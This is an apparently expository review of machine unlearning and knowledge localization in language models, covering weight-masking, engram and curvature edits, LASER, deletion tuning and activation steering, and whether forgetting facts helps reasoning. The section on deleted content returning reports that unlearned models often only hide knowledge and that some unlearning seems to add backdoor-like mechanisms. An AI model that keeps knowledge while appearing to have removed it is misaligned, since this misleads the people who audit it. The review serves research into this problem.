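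Suppose that switching off weight A raises the forget loss by 3 and the retain loss by 0.1, while switching off weight B raises them by 4 and 5. An earlier version, Subnet, used only the forget set and would have selected B. Balanced Subnet selects A because switching it off lowers the combined quantity (retain loss minus forget loss) by 2.9, whereas switching off B would raise it by 1.

The edited OLMo-2 7B stopped reciting the listed passages but kept most unseen quotations. It answered many memorized prompts by repeating the word "measure", probably because of this objective. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, which has no upper limit. Lowering the correct token's probability from 1% to one in a million raises its loss from 4.6 to 13.8. The objective doesn't reward a sensible alternative, and the retain set doesn't include the memorized prompts, so a mask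 scores well if it makes the model put nearly all its probability on one irrelevant word. Once the model has written that word a few times, the repetition makes it more likely to write the word again.

A model that was never trained on the passage would produce fluent but wrong text. Repeated nonsense suggests that the mask blocks the passage without making the model equivalent to one that was never trained on it.

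### Early doubts about a single location

By the time Balanced Subnet appeared, researchers already had reasons to doubt that a memory sits in one place.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini and colleagues tested the common belief that image classifiers memorize unusual examples in their last few layers. They reset individual layers of trained networks to their weights from earlier in training and checked whether the networks lost the memorized labels. Most layers were unnecessary for those labels, and the ones that mattered were generally not the last. Although the memorized labels were not confined to a single layer, switching off about five neurons or channels (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image) was often enough to make a network lose one of them.

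*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) studied facts in the language model GPT-J using a method called causal tracing. The method gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", adds noise to the vectors for the subject so that the model fails, and then restores the original vectors a few at a time. The layers where restoration brings back the answer seem to hold the fact. But when Hase and colleagues edited the fact in different layers, the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. This can happen because a later layer can override what an earlier one retrieved, so an edit can change the model's answer without changing the weights where the fact is stored.

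Passages that a model can recite verbatim are also hard to unlearn. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), Huang and colleagues inserted chosen passages into the training data of Pythia models and compared the results with models that had not seen them. Later checkpoints, which were better at language, memorized the passages more readily, and recitation relied heavily on general language ability. Any competent model can complete "the defendant pleaded not" with "guilty", so a model may need to store only the words of a passage that it can't predict. Deleting everything that contributes to recitation would then damage the model's general language ability, while deleting only the stored part would leave much of the text easy to reconstruct. In their tests, unlearning methods often failed to remove the passages and also made the models worse at language.

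### Dividing each direction between a memory and everything else

Even if memories share directions with other content, an edit might remove only the target memory's portion of each direction. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for that portion. In neuroscience, an engram is the physical trace of a memory, and the formula is meant to identify an equivalent in each weight matrix W.

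Let the columns of X⁺ be the vectors that enter the matrix when the model reads the target content, and let the columns of X⁻ be the vectors for reference content that the edit should spare. The engram W⁺ should respond to the target just as W does and ignore everything else:

W⁺X⁺ = WX⁺ and W⁺X⁻ = 0

With many more inputs than dimensions, usually no matrix satisfies both conditions. The best compromise minimizes the total squared error:

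‖(W⁺ − W)X⁺‖² + ‖W⁺X⁻‖²

Write Σ⁺ for X⁺X⁺ᵀ and Σ⁻ for X⁻X⁻ᵀ, which record how strongly each kind of content uses each input direction. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives

(W⁺ − W)Σ⁺ + W⁺Σ⁻ = 0

and solving for W⁺ gives the estimator:

W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, which works like an ordinary inverse but skips directions that no input uses. To unlearn the target, the method replaces W with W − αW⁺, where α sets the strength of the edit. Kwon and colleagues present the formula for W⁺ as the solution when W⁺ must map every reference input to zero. If those inputs cover every direction, however, only W⁺ = 0 meets that condition. They acknowledge that in practice the formula acts as a soft filter.

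For a small example, take a matrix with two inputs, one output and weights (2, 3). The target inputs are (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the reference inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 3). The target's total squared strength is 9 along the first direction and 1 along the second, and the reference's is 1 and 9. The target therefore accounts for 9/10 of the use of the first direction and 1/10 of the use of the second, so

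W⁺ = (2 × 0.9, 3 × 0.1) = (1.8, 0.3)

With α = 1, the edited weights are (0.2, 2.7).

| Input | Kind | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | Target | 6 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | Target | 3 | 2.7 |
| (1, 0) | Reference | 2 | 0.2 |
| (0, 3) | Reference | 9 | 8.1 |

The edit removes nearly all of the first target input's output, but not the second's, because the reference content uses the second's direction more. The first reference input also loses 90% of its output because it shares a direction with the target. Changing α can't fix this, since it scales the target and reference losses together. The result also depends on the amount of reference data. With 100 copies of each reference input, the target's share of the first direction falls from 90% to 8%, and the same edit barely affects that direction.

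Up to scale, Σ⁺ + Σ⁻ is the input factor in K-FAC's approximation of curvature. Kwon and colleagues show that if every output direction matters equally, subtracting W⁺ is a step toward zero output on the target, with the change in each direction divided by its curvature. The curvature edit deletes low-curvature components regardless of what they contain, whereas the engram edit removes only the target's share of each direction's use.

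### What the engram edit does in a language model

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on these authors, then try to make it forget some of them. Since the authors don't exist, researchers can compare the result with a model that never learned about the forgotten ones. Forget quality is the base-10 logarithm of a p-value from that comparison, so a score near 0 means that the test found little difference between the two models. SimNPO, one of the stronger rival methods, trains a model to make the forgotten answers unlikely, and changes the model less as those answers become less likely.

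| Version | Exact memorization | Forget quality | Utility | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.000 | −21.41 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Engram, equal strength everywhere | 0.007 | −0.61 | 0.880 | 0.483 |
| Engram, adjusted by layer | 0.028 | −0.06 | 0.926 | 0.645 |
| SimNPO | 0.104 | −0.09 | 0.971 | 0.923 |

The adjusted engram edit suppressed the memorized answers better than SimNPO but reduced the model's utility more. It also did much worse on privacy, which measures whether an attacker could still tell that the forgotten data had been used in training. But it took only about two minutes, while methods that retrain the model took tens of minutes and used roughly thirty times the computation.

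The adjustment strengthens the edit where W⁺ is large relative to W. This was mostly the case in the attention layers' query and key matrices, which determine where in the text the model looks for information, and in the MLPs' gate matrices. Editing only these matrices scored as well overall as editing all of them. A layer's query, key and value matrices all read the same vector, so the formula applies the same filter to each. The difference must come from the weights, which respond more strongly to the target's directions in the query and key matrices than in the value matrix, which carries the information that attention passes on. One interpretation is that the edit mainly disrupts how the model looks up the authors and leaves some of the information it would have found.

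These results provide little evidence about reasoning. TOFU's utility score comes from questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, so a model could lose its ability to do arithmetic without its score falling. The facts about invented authors may also be easy to isolate because the model learned them in a short, separate round of training, whereas facts from pretraining have had much longer to become mixed with the model's other knowledge.

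### Changing only the flat directions

The engram edit calculates its weight change in one step. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the change, but only along directions that have little effect on how the model handles text chosen for protection. The same method can teach a model something or make it forget.

They choose a preservation set and define a preservation loss, which measures how far the changed model's output probabilities have moved from the original's on that text. Before any change the loss is zero, and since it can't be negative, its slope there is zero too. A small change Δ to the weights therefore costs approximately

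½ΔᵀGΔ

where G is the curvature, which they estimate with K-FAC. For each weight matrix, they set aside the sharpest input directions and the sharpest output directions, enough to account for a chosen share of the total, such as 90%. Training may propose any change δ, but the method applies only

ΔW = P_out δ P_in

where P_out and P_in remove everything along the directions set aside. Let κ be the highest curvature still allowed, which is the product of the largest remaining output eigenvalue and the largest remaining input eigenvalue. Adding up the cost over the edited matrices gives the preservation bound:

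preservation loss ≤ ½ Σ κ‖ΔW‖²

Suppose the largest remaining eigenvalues are 0.2 and 0.1, so κ = 0.02. A change with a squared size of 1 would then raise the loss by at most 0.01. The same change along a component with eigenvalues of 4 and 3 would raise it by 6.

The bound relies on K-FAC and assumes the change is small. Xiao and colleagues measured the drift of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after unlearning and found it was larger than the approximation predicted, although the measured drift, the approximation and the bound all rose and fell together. The bound is therefore useful for choosing between settings, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how much a real model will change.

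They also tested unlearning on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on the Books part of the MUSE benchmark with Llama-2-7B. In MUSE Books, a model must forget the text of the Harry Potter novels while keeping knowledge from a fan encyclopedia about them. The table shows results with the SimNPO objective, when the TOFU model had to forget 10% of the authors.

| Version | TOFU: probability of forgotten answers | TOFU: utility | MUSE: recitation | MUSE: knowledge to keep |
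|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.2 | 62.7 | 99.7 | 69.1 |
| Retrained without the content | 10.6 | 64.6 | 14.2 | 68.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.4 | 38.9 | 23.3 | 46.8 |
| CurvDelta | 6.5 | 63.2 | 11.6 | 55.8 |

On TOFU, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the model's utility by more than a third, while CurvDelta did not reduce it. Xiao and colleagues describe retention as close to that of a retrained model. This is accurate for TOFU but overstated for MUSE, where the model lost about a fifth of the knowledge it was meant to keep. That knowledge was about the same books as the forgotten text, so it probably had the most in common with it.

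CurvDelta also pushed both forgetting scores below those of the retrained models. A model never trained on an author still assigns the right answer some probability by chance. Scores below that level suggest that the edited model has learned to avoid the answer rather than lost the information.

Xiao and colleagues showed that the choice of directions matters by comparing flat directions with equal numbers of sharp and random ones on the 3-billion-parameter model. When they changed the model along the flat directions, it forgot more, with little loss of utility. When they used the sharp or random directions, it forgot less and lost utility at the highest learning rate. This shows that a model can learn to suppress memories along the flat directions but, for the reason Hase and colleagues' result gives, not that the memories were stored there.

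Flat directions can also hold skills. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples with the same restriction, using 256 samples of web text as the preservation set. The model scored 58.4% on GSM8K, compared with 59.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its average score on three knowledge tests fell from 45.6% to 41.8%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 31.7%. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0% on GSM8K, so part of the gain was probably learning to give answers in the expected form. Even so, much of what the model learned about solving word problems fitted into directions that it hardly uses for web text. That makes it less surprising that OLMo-2 7B lost so much arithmetic ability when Merullo and colleagues deleted directions of this kind.

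### Facts built from shared parts

Both of these edits work on directions that combine many neurons. In November 2026, two studies argued that researchers had been wrong to largely give up on single neurons. Researchers had done so because one neuron often activates on several unrelated inputs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in MLPs are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output.

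On that measure, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated concepts may serve a single function. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

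They then switched off or altered neurons to see what it takes to make a model get a fact wrong. It usually took many neurons, so facts are spread out. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still see what they stand for.

A fact can be hard to delete even when we can interpret its parts. Switching off the "John" neuron to erase who wrote the Gospel would probably weaken the answer about the software too. If most facts are assembled this way, very few neurons belong to a single fact, and only the combination is specific to it. In Maini and colleagues' image classifiers, removing about five neurons could erase a memorized label, but the memorized examples were unusual or mislabeled pictures, which have less in common with the rest of what a network has learned than a true fact does.

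The problem may be worse in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to limit the rise in their loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number grew about twentyfold. These figures cover everything a model does with a token, not just the recall of one fact, but they are still a reason to be careful about applying unlearning results from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to much larger ones.

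### Skills that depend on content

So far the collateral damage has mostly been to other knowledge. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) looked for damage to a reasoning skill. They studied which kinds of training text support which abilities in OLMo3-7B, whose training data are public, and then made the model unlearn some of that text.

They sampled 5.68 million documents from the training data and sorted them into 24 topics and 24 formats. They then estimated each document's influence on four benchmarks by comparing gradients. A document scores highly if a training step on it would improve the model's benchmark answers. SocialIQA tests reasoning about people's feelings and intentions, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two benchmarks are parts of MMLU, one testing knowledge of social science and the other knowledge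 of science and engineering.

SocialIQA drew on literature, writing about social life, customer-support exchanges and question-and-answer threads, while the other three benchmarks relied more on documentation and technical writing. The sources for the two reasoning tests also differed more than those for the two knowledge tests. An advocate of the cognitive core might have expected the opposite, since a general ability to reason should draw on similar text whatever the subject.

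Influence scores are only estimates, so the researchers checked them by unlearning. In each topic, they trained a small change to the weights to make the model forget the most influential documents, and did the same with random documents from that topic. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, reports in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) that forgetting the most influential literature lowered the SocialIQA score more than forgetting random literature did. The table gives Matlin and colleagues' results across all 24 topics, with three runs each.

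| Benchmark | Median extra loss from forgetting influential documents (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social science | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Applying the procedure to the targeted documents lowered the SocialIQA reasoning score more than applying it to other documents on the same topic did. This is direct evidence that content and skill overlap for that benchmark. The researchers report the same selective effect in two other 7-billion-parameter models, Comma and DCLM-Baseline. The result supports Goedecke's suggestion that a model's abilities depend on some of the particular examples it has read.

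The effect is small, though, and appears clearly on only one of the four benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the supposedly influential documents did slightly less harm than forgetting random ones. The claim that social and scientific reasoning come from different sources therefore has causal support only for social reasoning. Even the SocialIQA result could have a simpler explanation. The influential documents often contained a lot of dialogue, as everyday social situations do, so the model may just have become worse at understanding dialogue. A reading test in the same style that requires no inference about people would help rule this out.

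A model can also keep a skill after it stops reproducing the content it learned the skill from. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", considers a company that trains its model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, which improves the model at mathematics in general. If the company later has to make the model unlearn the solutions, it can stop the model from reproducing them and pass a test that checks only for reproduction, while the improvement remains. Checking whether their influence is gone would require testing the model on mathematics it has never seen.

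### When deleted content returns

An unlearned model that gives no answer may have lost the content or may only have stopped expressing it. Further training can help distinguish the two cases, and the results usually suggest that the model still has the content. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues report that a little fine-tuning reverses current unlearning methods.

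A model retrained on a passage it was made to unlearn might be learning it anew, so the passage's return doesn't prove that it was still in the weights. One check is whether the model learns the passage faster than a model that never saw it. Another is to train on different material and see whether the passage still returns. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites studies in which suppressed content came back after training on independent facts. Those facts could not have supplied the missing answers, so the answers must have remained in the weights. The same paper cites evidence that unlearning can leave gaps in neighboring knowledge, so an edit can fail to remove its target and still damage other knowledge.

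Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reached a similar conclusion by looking inside publicly available models that had been through unlearning. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it. In some cases the training seems to have added something like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes the model's behavior when a certain kind of input appears.

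Lee and colleagues also tried an idealized form of unlearning, in which they trained a model to imitate the outputs of another model that had never seen the unwanted content. Even this unlearning was easy to reverse. Two models can therefore behave almost identically on every test while one still holds the content, so testing outputs cannot show that the content is gone. Such tests also cannot show how much reasoning would survive removal, because a model that has only suppressed its memories keeps whatever support they gave to its other abilities.

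Training a new, randomly initialized network to imitate the unlearned model did help. The new network learned the behavior the researchers wanted without the suppressed abilities, because it learned only from the unlearned model's outputs and didn't inherit its weights. This amounts to building another model, which takes considerable computation. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes confining memories to known parts of the network during the original training.

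## Whether removing knowledge improves reasoning in language models

Karpathy suspects that memorized text interferes with a language model's reasoning. If he is right, removing some of it should raise reasoning scores, much as deleting memorized wrong labels made a vision transformer more accurate. Several studies report that a language model improved after researchers deleted or suppressed part of it. Such a result supports his view only if the change removed knowledge and the score that rose measures reasoning. The gain should also appear on tasks not used to choose the change, because an edit tuned to one benchmark may only correct for a quirk of that benchmark.

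### Keeping the strongest components of one matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, made an influential early claim of this kind. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), uses SVD truncation, which Merullo and colleagues later compared with the curvature edit. LASER keeps the strongest components of a single matrix and deletes the rest, with no retraining. For one set of factual questions, the best edit to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept only 1% of the components of an MLP matrix in the last layer.

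Sharma and colleagues had no rule for picking the matrix, so for each model and task they tried editing the MLP matrices in every layer at several strengths (about 400 possible edits for GPT-J). They chose the edit that scored best on 20% of the task's questions and reported its accuracy on the other 80%.

| Task | GPT-J before | GPT-J after | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
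| CounterFact (facts) | 13.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 51.8% | 65.9% | 59.5% | 62.0% |
| Gender, from a short biography | 70.9% | 97.5% | 75.5% | 88.4% |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.2% | 56.2% | 59.3% | 64.5% |
| HotPotQA (combining several facts) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1% | 38.3% | 44.8% | 63.4% |

Most of the large gains are on tasks involving facts and biographies. Scores on HotPotQA, which requires a model to combine several facts, hardly changed. The only large gain on a reasoning task is Llama 2's on epistemic reasoning, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Emma knows that James thinks there is milk in the fridge" implies that James thinks there is milk in the fridge.

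That gain may not involve any reasoning. The task has two possible answers, and two very different models, GPT-J and RoBERTa, both scored exactly 37.1% before the edit. This is unlikely unless each model gave the same answer to every question. If they did, always giving the other answer would score 62.9%. Llama 2's score after the edit is only half a point higher than that, or about eight questions out of 1,600, so the edit may just have changed which answer the model gives more often.

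The gender task shows that accuracy can rise even when the model gives the right answer less probability. After the edit, GPT-J ranked the right word above the wrong one more often, which raised its accuracy to 97.5%. But its average loss on the right word also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20, which corresponds to a drop in typical probability from about 2.1% to 1.5%.

The best layer to edit also varied by task. In GPT-J it was the last of 28 layers for CounterFact, the 15th for gender, and the 8th for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The rows of the table therefore describe different edited models. Sharma and colleagues do not report how the model edited for one task performs on the others. Their main check on general ability was perplexity, which rose from 4.8 to 5.0 on text like GPT-J's training data.

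### Facts that became easier to reach

LASER improved GPT-J's factual answers by making stored knowledge easier to reach rather than by removing facts. The edited model could only have produced the newly correct answers from its remaining weights. On CounterFact questions that only the edited model answered correctly, the unedited model had often answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". The improvement was greatest for facts that appear rarely in the training data. The curvature edit had the opposite effect on OLMo-2 7B, which lost rare facts first.

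Sharma and colleagues then ran the model with only the deleted components in the edited matrix. It gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that these weaker components add answers that conflict with those from the stronger components, and that the full model's output is a vague compromise between them.

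*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) explains where the common words come from. Given "Madrid is located in", the language model Pythia-1B assigned a probability of 49.9% to "the" and 7.9% to "Spain". After LASER, "the" fell to 2.7% and "Spain" rose to 30.0%. But the unedited model's full continuation was "the north of Spain", so a test that accepts only one token would miss that it named the country. The unedited model also produced "Spain" when the prompt was "Madrid is located in the country of".

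They also trained a small two-layer transformer on a task in which a trigger word should be followed by a word from earlier in the sequence. Half the time, the training data instead put the same meaningless word after the trigger. The second layer's MLP learned the meaningless word, while attention learned to find the right one. When they removed that MLP, the model gave the right word with a probability of about 98%.

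A simplified version of the model shows why the work divides this way. Let α be how often the meaningless word appears and N the number of ordinary words. After one step of training, the two parts of the model favor the meaningless word by about

η₁α (through the MLP) and η₂α/N (through attention)

where η₁ and η₂ are their learning rates. Every example pushes the MLP in the same direction, while the push on attention is N times weaker at the same learning rate. With 65 characters to choose from, as in their experiment, the MLP would learn the association long before attention did.

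If this explanation is right, LASER should help when a common phrase competes with the right answer and do little otherwise. Chen and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, varying the number of solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy after LASER, in percentage points.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | +10.1 | +2.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
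| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.4 | +0.7 | −1.7 | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.8 | −2.7 |

The only large gain was Phi-3's with one example in the prompt, and it disappears with more examples. Phi-3 scored 82.7% with eight examples and no LASER, compared with 66.1% with one example and LASER. More examples probably show the model what kind of answer to write, which would leave LASER with less to correct. If deleting the weak components had improved the arithmetic or planning itself, the gain should have persisted with eight examples.

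Weak components can also hold information that a model needs. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a variant of LASER, so the relevant comparisons are studies that cut more broadly. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), small networks performed at chance when every main matrix kept only the 50 strongest components of what it had learned, although these held about 88% of the total squared strength. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) reports that deleting the weakest 5% of the components of a fine-tuning update lowered accuracy, both on familiar data and on data of a different kind. On 20 smaller tasks, however, keeping only 5% of the components preserved nearly all the accuracy. Whether weak components matter therefore depends on the task, which is consistent with LASER's need for a new search each time.

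### Deleting weights to train a model

Lu, Yang and colleagues reported a much stronger result in November 2026, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*. They made language models better at mathematics by setting fewer than 0.05% of their weights to zero and changing nothing else. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is fewer than 4 million.

Their method, Deletion Tuning, learns which weights to delete. It works on the MLPs' gate matrices, which control how strongly each neuron passes on its signal. Each weight w in these matrices gets an adjustable score G, and during training the model uses

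w × σ(αG), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The number α rises from 1,000 to 10,000. A weight with a score of 0.001 starts at 73% of its original value and ends at 99.995%, while one with a score of −0.001 starts at 27% and ends at 0.005%. The gradual change lets ordinary training adjust the scores. At the end, weights with positive scores return to exactly their original values and the others become zero.

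In the main experiments, the scores came from reinforcement learning. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, a program checked the answers, and training made the better solutions in each group more likely. The table compares the result with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

| Model | Test | Before | Full fine-tuning | Deletion Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B-Instruct | GSM8K | 1.2% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
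| Llama3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 60.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Six mathematics tests | 40.2% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Six mathematics tests | 44.4% | 54.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Six mathematics tests | 49.4% | 58.4% | 58.5% |

Deletion Tuning did worse than full fine-tuning in the smaller models but matched it from 7 billion parameters up. The gains come from the choice of which weights to delete. Lu and colleagues also pruned the models with Wanda alone, the method that supplied Deletion Tuning's starting scores, and even the best of eight pruning levels scored within 2.4 points of the original model.

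These real gains in mathematics come from deletion alone, but the deletions are unlikely to help by removing knowledge. Deleting a weight of 0.02 has the same effect as adding −0.02 to it. With hundreds of millions of weights to choose from, training can find a set of such changes that together push the model in almost any useful direction. Lu and colleagues also found that, on three geometric measures, the overall changes resembled those of full fine-tuning more closely than the changes from other compact training methods did.

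The method can also raise scores on tests of knowledge. Training Llama3.2-3B-Instruct with it on the subjects of MMLU-Pro, which include law and history, raised average accuracy from 12.6% to 22.3%. On a set of chemistry questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 32.4% to 70.6%. These gains would be odd if the method improved mathematics by removing facts.

During the GSM8K training, each of the three Llama models stayed within one point of its original average score on six unrelated tests, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. Full fine-tuning lowered the average by 1.3 to 3.1 points. The average can hide a loss, since a six-point drop on MMLU alone would lower it by only one point, and none of the six tests asks a model to recall facts in its own words. Still, these results don't suggest that much knowledge disappeared.

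Most of the improvement in mathematics seems to come from more reliable use of skills the models already had. Before training, Llama3-8B-Instruct solved 53.2% of GSM8K problems per randomly sampled attempt, but it solved 95.3% at least once in 128 attempts. Deletion Tuning raised the per-attempt rate to 81.8%.

Lu and colleagues argue that the model also gained new capabilities, because it solved 99.6% of the problems at least once in 128 attempts. On the six harder tests, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the same measure rose from 74.0% to 80.1%. This shows that training did more than raise the success rate on problems the model already solved often. But a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing all 128 (0.995¹²⁸ ≈ 0.53), so the model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems before training.

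### Fifteen forgotten cities

*Digital Metabolism* claims that a language model reasons in a more structured way after it forgets facts, which would support Karpathy's suspicion. Its evidence comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, and 15 facts about which country a city is in.

The model is trained to prevent a simple classifier from identifying the city from its activity in layer 20. Training also rewards the model for naming the right country when the prompt supplies the fact and penalizes it for naming that country when the prompt doesn't. Another term in the loss keeps the model's other predictions close to the original model's.

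The model appeared to forget the facts. Without help from the prompt, its recall fell from 100% to zero, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, which is chance level for 15 cities. A version trained only to use facts in the prompt kept 95% of its recall. *Digital Metabolism* acknowledges that the facts could survive in other layers or in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

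The evidence on reasoning is far weaker. The study reports no GSM8K score from before or after the training, only two sample problems, both of which the original model solved. The new model's solutions differed in presentation, with the work divided into "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. The study also describes a comparison model trained only to make the facts unlikely, but the main results omit it, so readers can't tell whether the new format came from the forgetting or from another part of the training. The study mentions that the term holding the model close to the original could have made its answers longer.

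The mathematics in the study doesn't predict better reasoning either. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss on facts, g₂ the gradient of the loss on reasoning, and δ a limit on how closely the two align, where 0 means that they are perpendicular. For a small step of size η along g₁,

|change in reasoning loss| ≤ ηδ‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ + terms of order η²

If the gradients are perpendicular, the step leaves reasoning almost unchanged. The bound suggests that forgetting may not harm reasoning, but it equally limits how much forgetting could improve it. The measured alignment of 0.11 was between recalling facts and reading them from the prompt, not between recalling facts and solving mathematics problems. Forgetting 15 facts also seems unlikely to free a noticeable part of a network with half a billion weights.

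### Does familiar material distract a model?

Researchers can test whether memory interferes with a model's reasoning by changing the text it reads instead of its weights. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 introductions from Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every article with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept the text coherent, so if an article gave 9 injured and 5 dead among 14 casualties, the new numbers also had to add up. The questions required the same steps as before, but training could not have taught the model about the invented subjects.

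All nine models did worse on the invented articles, whereas they should have done better if memorized facts mainly got in the way. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the article, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Over all the questions, the accuracy of the strongest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

Direct interference from memory was also rare. When a model got a reasoning question about an invented article wrong, its answer matched the one for the real article only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. A model that answered from memorized facts instead of the text would have given the real article's answer much more often.

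Interference seems to occur when real and invented details mix. Tighidet and colleagues replaced a growing share of the names and numbers at random. Accuracy fell until about half of them were invented, then partly recovered as the rest changed too. A half-changed article makes false statements about people and places the model knows, so the text conflicts with the model's memory. There is less conflict when all the details are invented. This is the best evidence here for Karpathy's suspicion, and it resembles his example of coding assistants that kept replacing an unusual routine with the standard one. However, most reasoning problems don't conflict with what the model knows.

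Models may do better on real articles because they already know some of the answers, or because invented names are harder to keep track of, so the advantage does not prove that knowledge improves reasoning. When the answer stayed the same in both versions, only three of the nine models did significantly worse on the invented articles, which suggests that knowing the answer accounts for part of the advantage. Either way, a model stripped of its facts would lose this help on every familiar subject and gain only where its memory had been wrong or did not apply.

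### A direction between recall and reasoning

Perhaps a model can keep its knowledge but rely on it less. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a signal that separates the two ways of answering. They used GPT-4o to sort exam questions by how much reasoning each required, and added mathematics problems to one group and factual questions to the other. Then they recorded a model's internal activity h at the end of each question and subtracted the averages:

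r = average h on reasoning questions − average h on recall questions

This direction r separated the two kinds of question in four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, across several subjects and languages. To steer a model, they changed its activity in one layer while it was answering:

h′ = h + αr

A positive α pushes the model toward the activity typical of reasoning questions, and a negative α pushes it toward recall. With positive values, Llama3-8B's GSM8K score rose from 49.0% to 53.1%, and the other three models gained 0.8 to 1.6 points. With negative values, Llama3-8B's score on PopQA, a test of facts, rose from 33.4% to 35.6%.

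In both cases, Hong and colleagues chose the sign by the type of task and tuned the strength on separate questions from the benchmarks, so the gains depend on knowing the type of question in advance. They also examined 184 questions that the model had answered wrongly and for which its activity lay on the unexpected side of the boundary. Steering toward the expected side raised accuracy on these from 0% to 21%. But accuracy on this set could only rise, and many of the questions offered ten or fewer options, so some of the 21% may be lucky guesses.

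Steering is weaker evidence than removing weights would be, because it leaves every stored fact in place, and researchers can bring recall back by changing the sign of α. Adding αr shifts a layer's activations by a fixed vector. That can change how the model uses its knowledge, but it can't show where the knowledge is stored or whether reasoning would survive without it. The direction may also capture other differences between the two groups of questions, such as whether they contain numbers or call for a longer answer.

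Hong and colleagues describe an operation that erases all activity along r, and one could make it permanent by building it into the weights that write to that layer. The edited model would lose a signal that distinguishes reasoning from recall, but would still contain the weights that store "Paris" and other facts. The results suggest that a model sometimes has a skill but fails to use it, which is also the most likely explanation for most of what Deletion Tuning achieves.

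### Harmful weights without a memory

When deleting part of a model improves it, the deleted part may not have held anything memorized. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines a case in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model was trained on its text in a single pass, so it had little chance to memorize passages through repetition.

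The model represents each of its 4,096 tokens with 256 numbers, so the tokens' directions have to overlap. Suppose three words share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the model writes (0, 1) to raise the second word's score by 1, it also raises the third word's score by 0.8, whether or not the third word ever appeared in that position in any text.

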